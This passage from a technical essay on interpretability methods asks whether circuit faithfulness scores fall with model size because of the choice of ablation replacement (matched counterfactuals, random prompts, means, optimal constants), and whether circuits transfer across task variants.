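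None of the Pythia studies measured how replacement error changes with model size, so the argument is unproven. Two results show that overwriting much of a large model need not cause a large error. Bhaskar and colleagues' circuit in Code Llama 13B matched the full model's performance with more than 99.96% of the edges ablated. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads, Li and Janson replaced the output of roughly the last dozen attention layers at the final token with optimal constants, and the loss was below 0.01. But both studies used training to find edges or constants that kept the output close to normal. This training favours combinations whose errors cancel, and a circuit built by hand does not go through it.

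### The counterfactual sets the question

Replacement activations can come from a prompt in which only the names are changed or from a random prompt, which may also differ in structure, length and the position of every name. A larger model may rely more on a cue that only one of these replacements removes.

Suppose every test prompt mentions "John" first and "Mary" second, and "Mary" is always the correct answer. A model could favour "Mary" because "John" is repeated, or because "Mary" came second. The circuit under test contains only the components that track repetition. Suppose also that the small model gets 90% of its logit difference from repetition and the large model gets 60%.

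| Replacement | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| "John gave" becomes "Mary gave" | 100% | 100% |
| Random prompts with other names | 90% | 60% |

The swap leaves the order of the first two names unchanged, so components outside the circuit that track order keep working. Activations from random prompts remove their contribution. Both rows are correct, but only the random-prompt row shows that the large model uses the second cue more.

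Random prompts also cause more spoofing when the sentences differ in structure. The greater-than prompts in Li and Janson's tests all use one template, so two of them differ only in the event and the year. On these prompts, the circuits from their search had a loss of 0.056 with random resampling, less than three times the 0.021 with matched counterfactuals. The IOI prompts use several templates, and the loss with resampling was 1.78, more than nine times the 0.19 with matched counterfactuals.

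Some tasks have no well-matched counterfactual. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts every later token by one position, so patching by position puts the activation for "a" where the activation for "city" should be. This could bias comparisons between models of different sizes. Researchers may test large models on harder, more natural tasks that require looser replacements, which would lower the scores even if model size had no effect.

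### Circuits that fail on another version of the task

Changing the wording of the clean prompts can matter as much as changing the replacement. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* made several versions of four tasks by varying their complexity, sentence structure or subject matter. One version of IOI has three people instead of two, and another uses single letters instead of names. For each version, it found a circuit containing 5% of the model's edges and tested that circuit on the other versions. A transfer counted as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the one found for that version by more than sampling noise could explain.

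| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Matching items to containers | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. The container task prompt lists which item is in which box and then asks about one box. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the first item scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A difference that large between two models would look like strong evidence of a size effect.

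A failed transfer could mean that the model processes the new prompts differently or that the new replacements remove different information, because each version has its own counterfactual prompts. The circuits for repeated sequences, however, transferred in every case. Bayat Makou and colleagues likewise found that copying circuits transferred between rare and common words, so sensitivity to the prompts seems to depend on the task.

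The results don't suggest that circuits in larger models are more sensitive to wording. None of the seven IOI pairs transferred both ways in GPT-2 small, compared with one in Llama-3.1 8B and two in Qwen-2.5 7B. However, these models come from three families, and keeping 5% of the edges leaves far more edges in the two larger ones.

A circuit found on a mixture of prompts is more robust but less informative. In Llama-3.1 8B, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the container task. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on containers. It combined edges from both tasks' circuits, so its high scores do not mean the model uses one mechanism for both.

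### Repeating the comparison with several replacements

Researchers can check whether the replacements cause a fall by repeating the test at every model size with matched counterfactuals, random prompts, means and optimal constants. Each mean should use the same number of prompts for every model. Researchers also need to search for a circuit separately with each type of replacement, because a circuit found with resampling may lack edges that are necessary under zero ablation.

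| Result as models grow | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Scores fall with random prompts but not with name swaps | The larger model relies more on cues that the swap leaves intact, or random prompts cause more spoofing in it |
| Scores fall with means and random prompts but not with optimal constants | Spoofing grows with size, or the constants compensate more in the larger model |
| Scores fall only with zeros | The larger model depends more on typical values |
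| Scores fall with every replacement | The replacement is unlikely to be the main cause |

Optimal constants need their own control because larger models have more numbers to train. With one constant for each head and MLP, training adjusts about 18,000 numbers in GPT-2 small and about 262,000 in a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Testing random circuits at every model size would show whether training these extra numbers is enough to give high scores to circuits that should fail.

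The same experiment would also supply the missing measurement of replacement error. Researchers could estimate spoofing by keeping the circuit fixed within each model and subtracting its loss under optimal constants from its loss under random resampling. Plotting that difference against the number of ablated components would show whether it grows as √n, grows faster or stays flat. Researchers could reasonably attribute a fall in faithfulness to model size only if it appears under every replacement, including those for which this difference stays flat.
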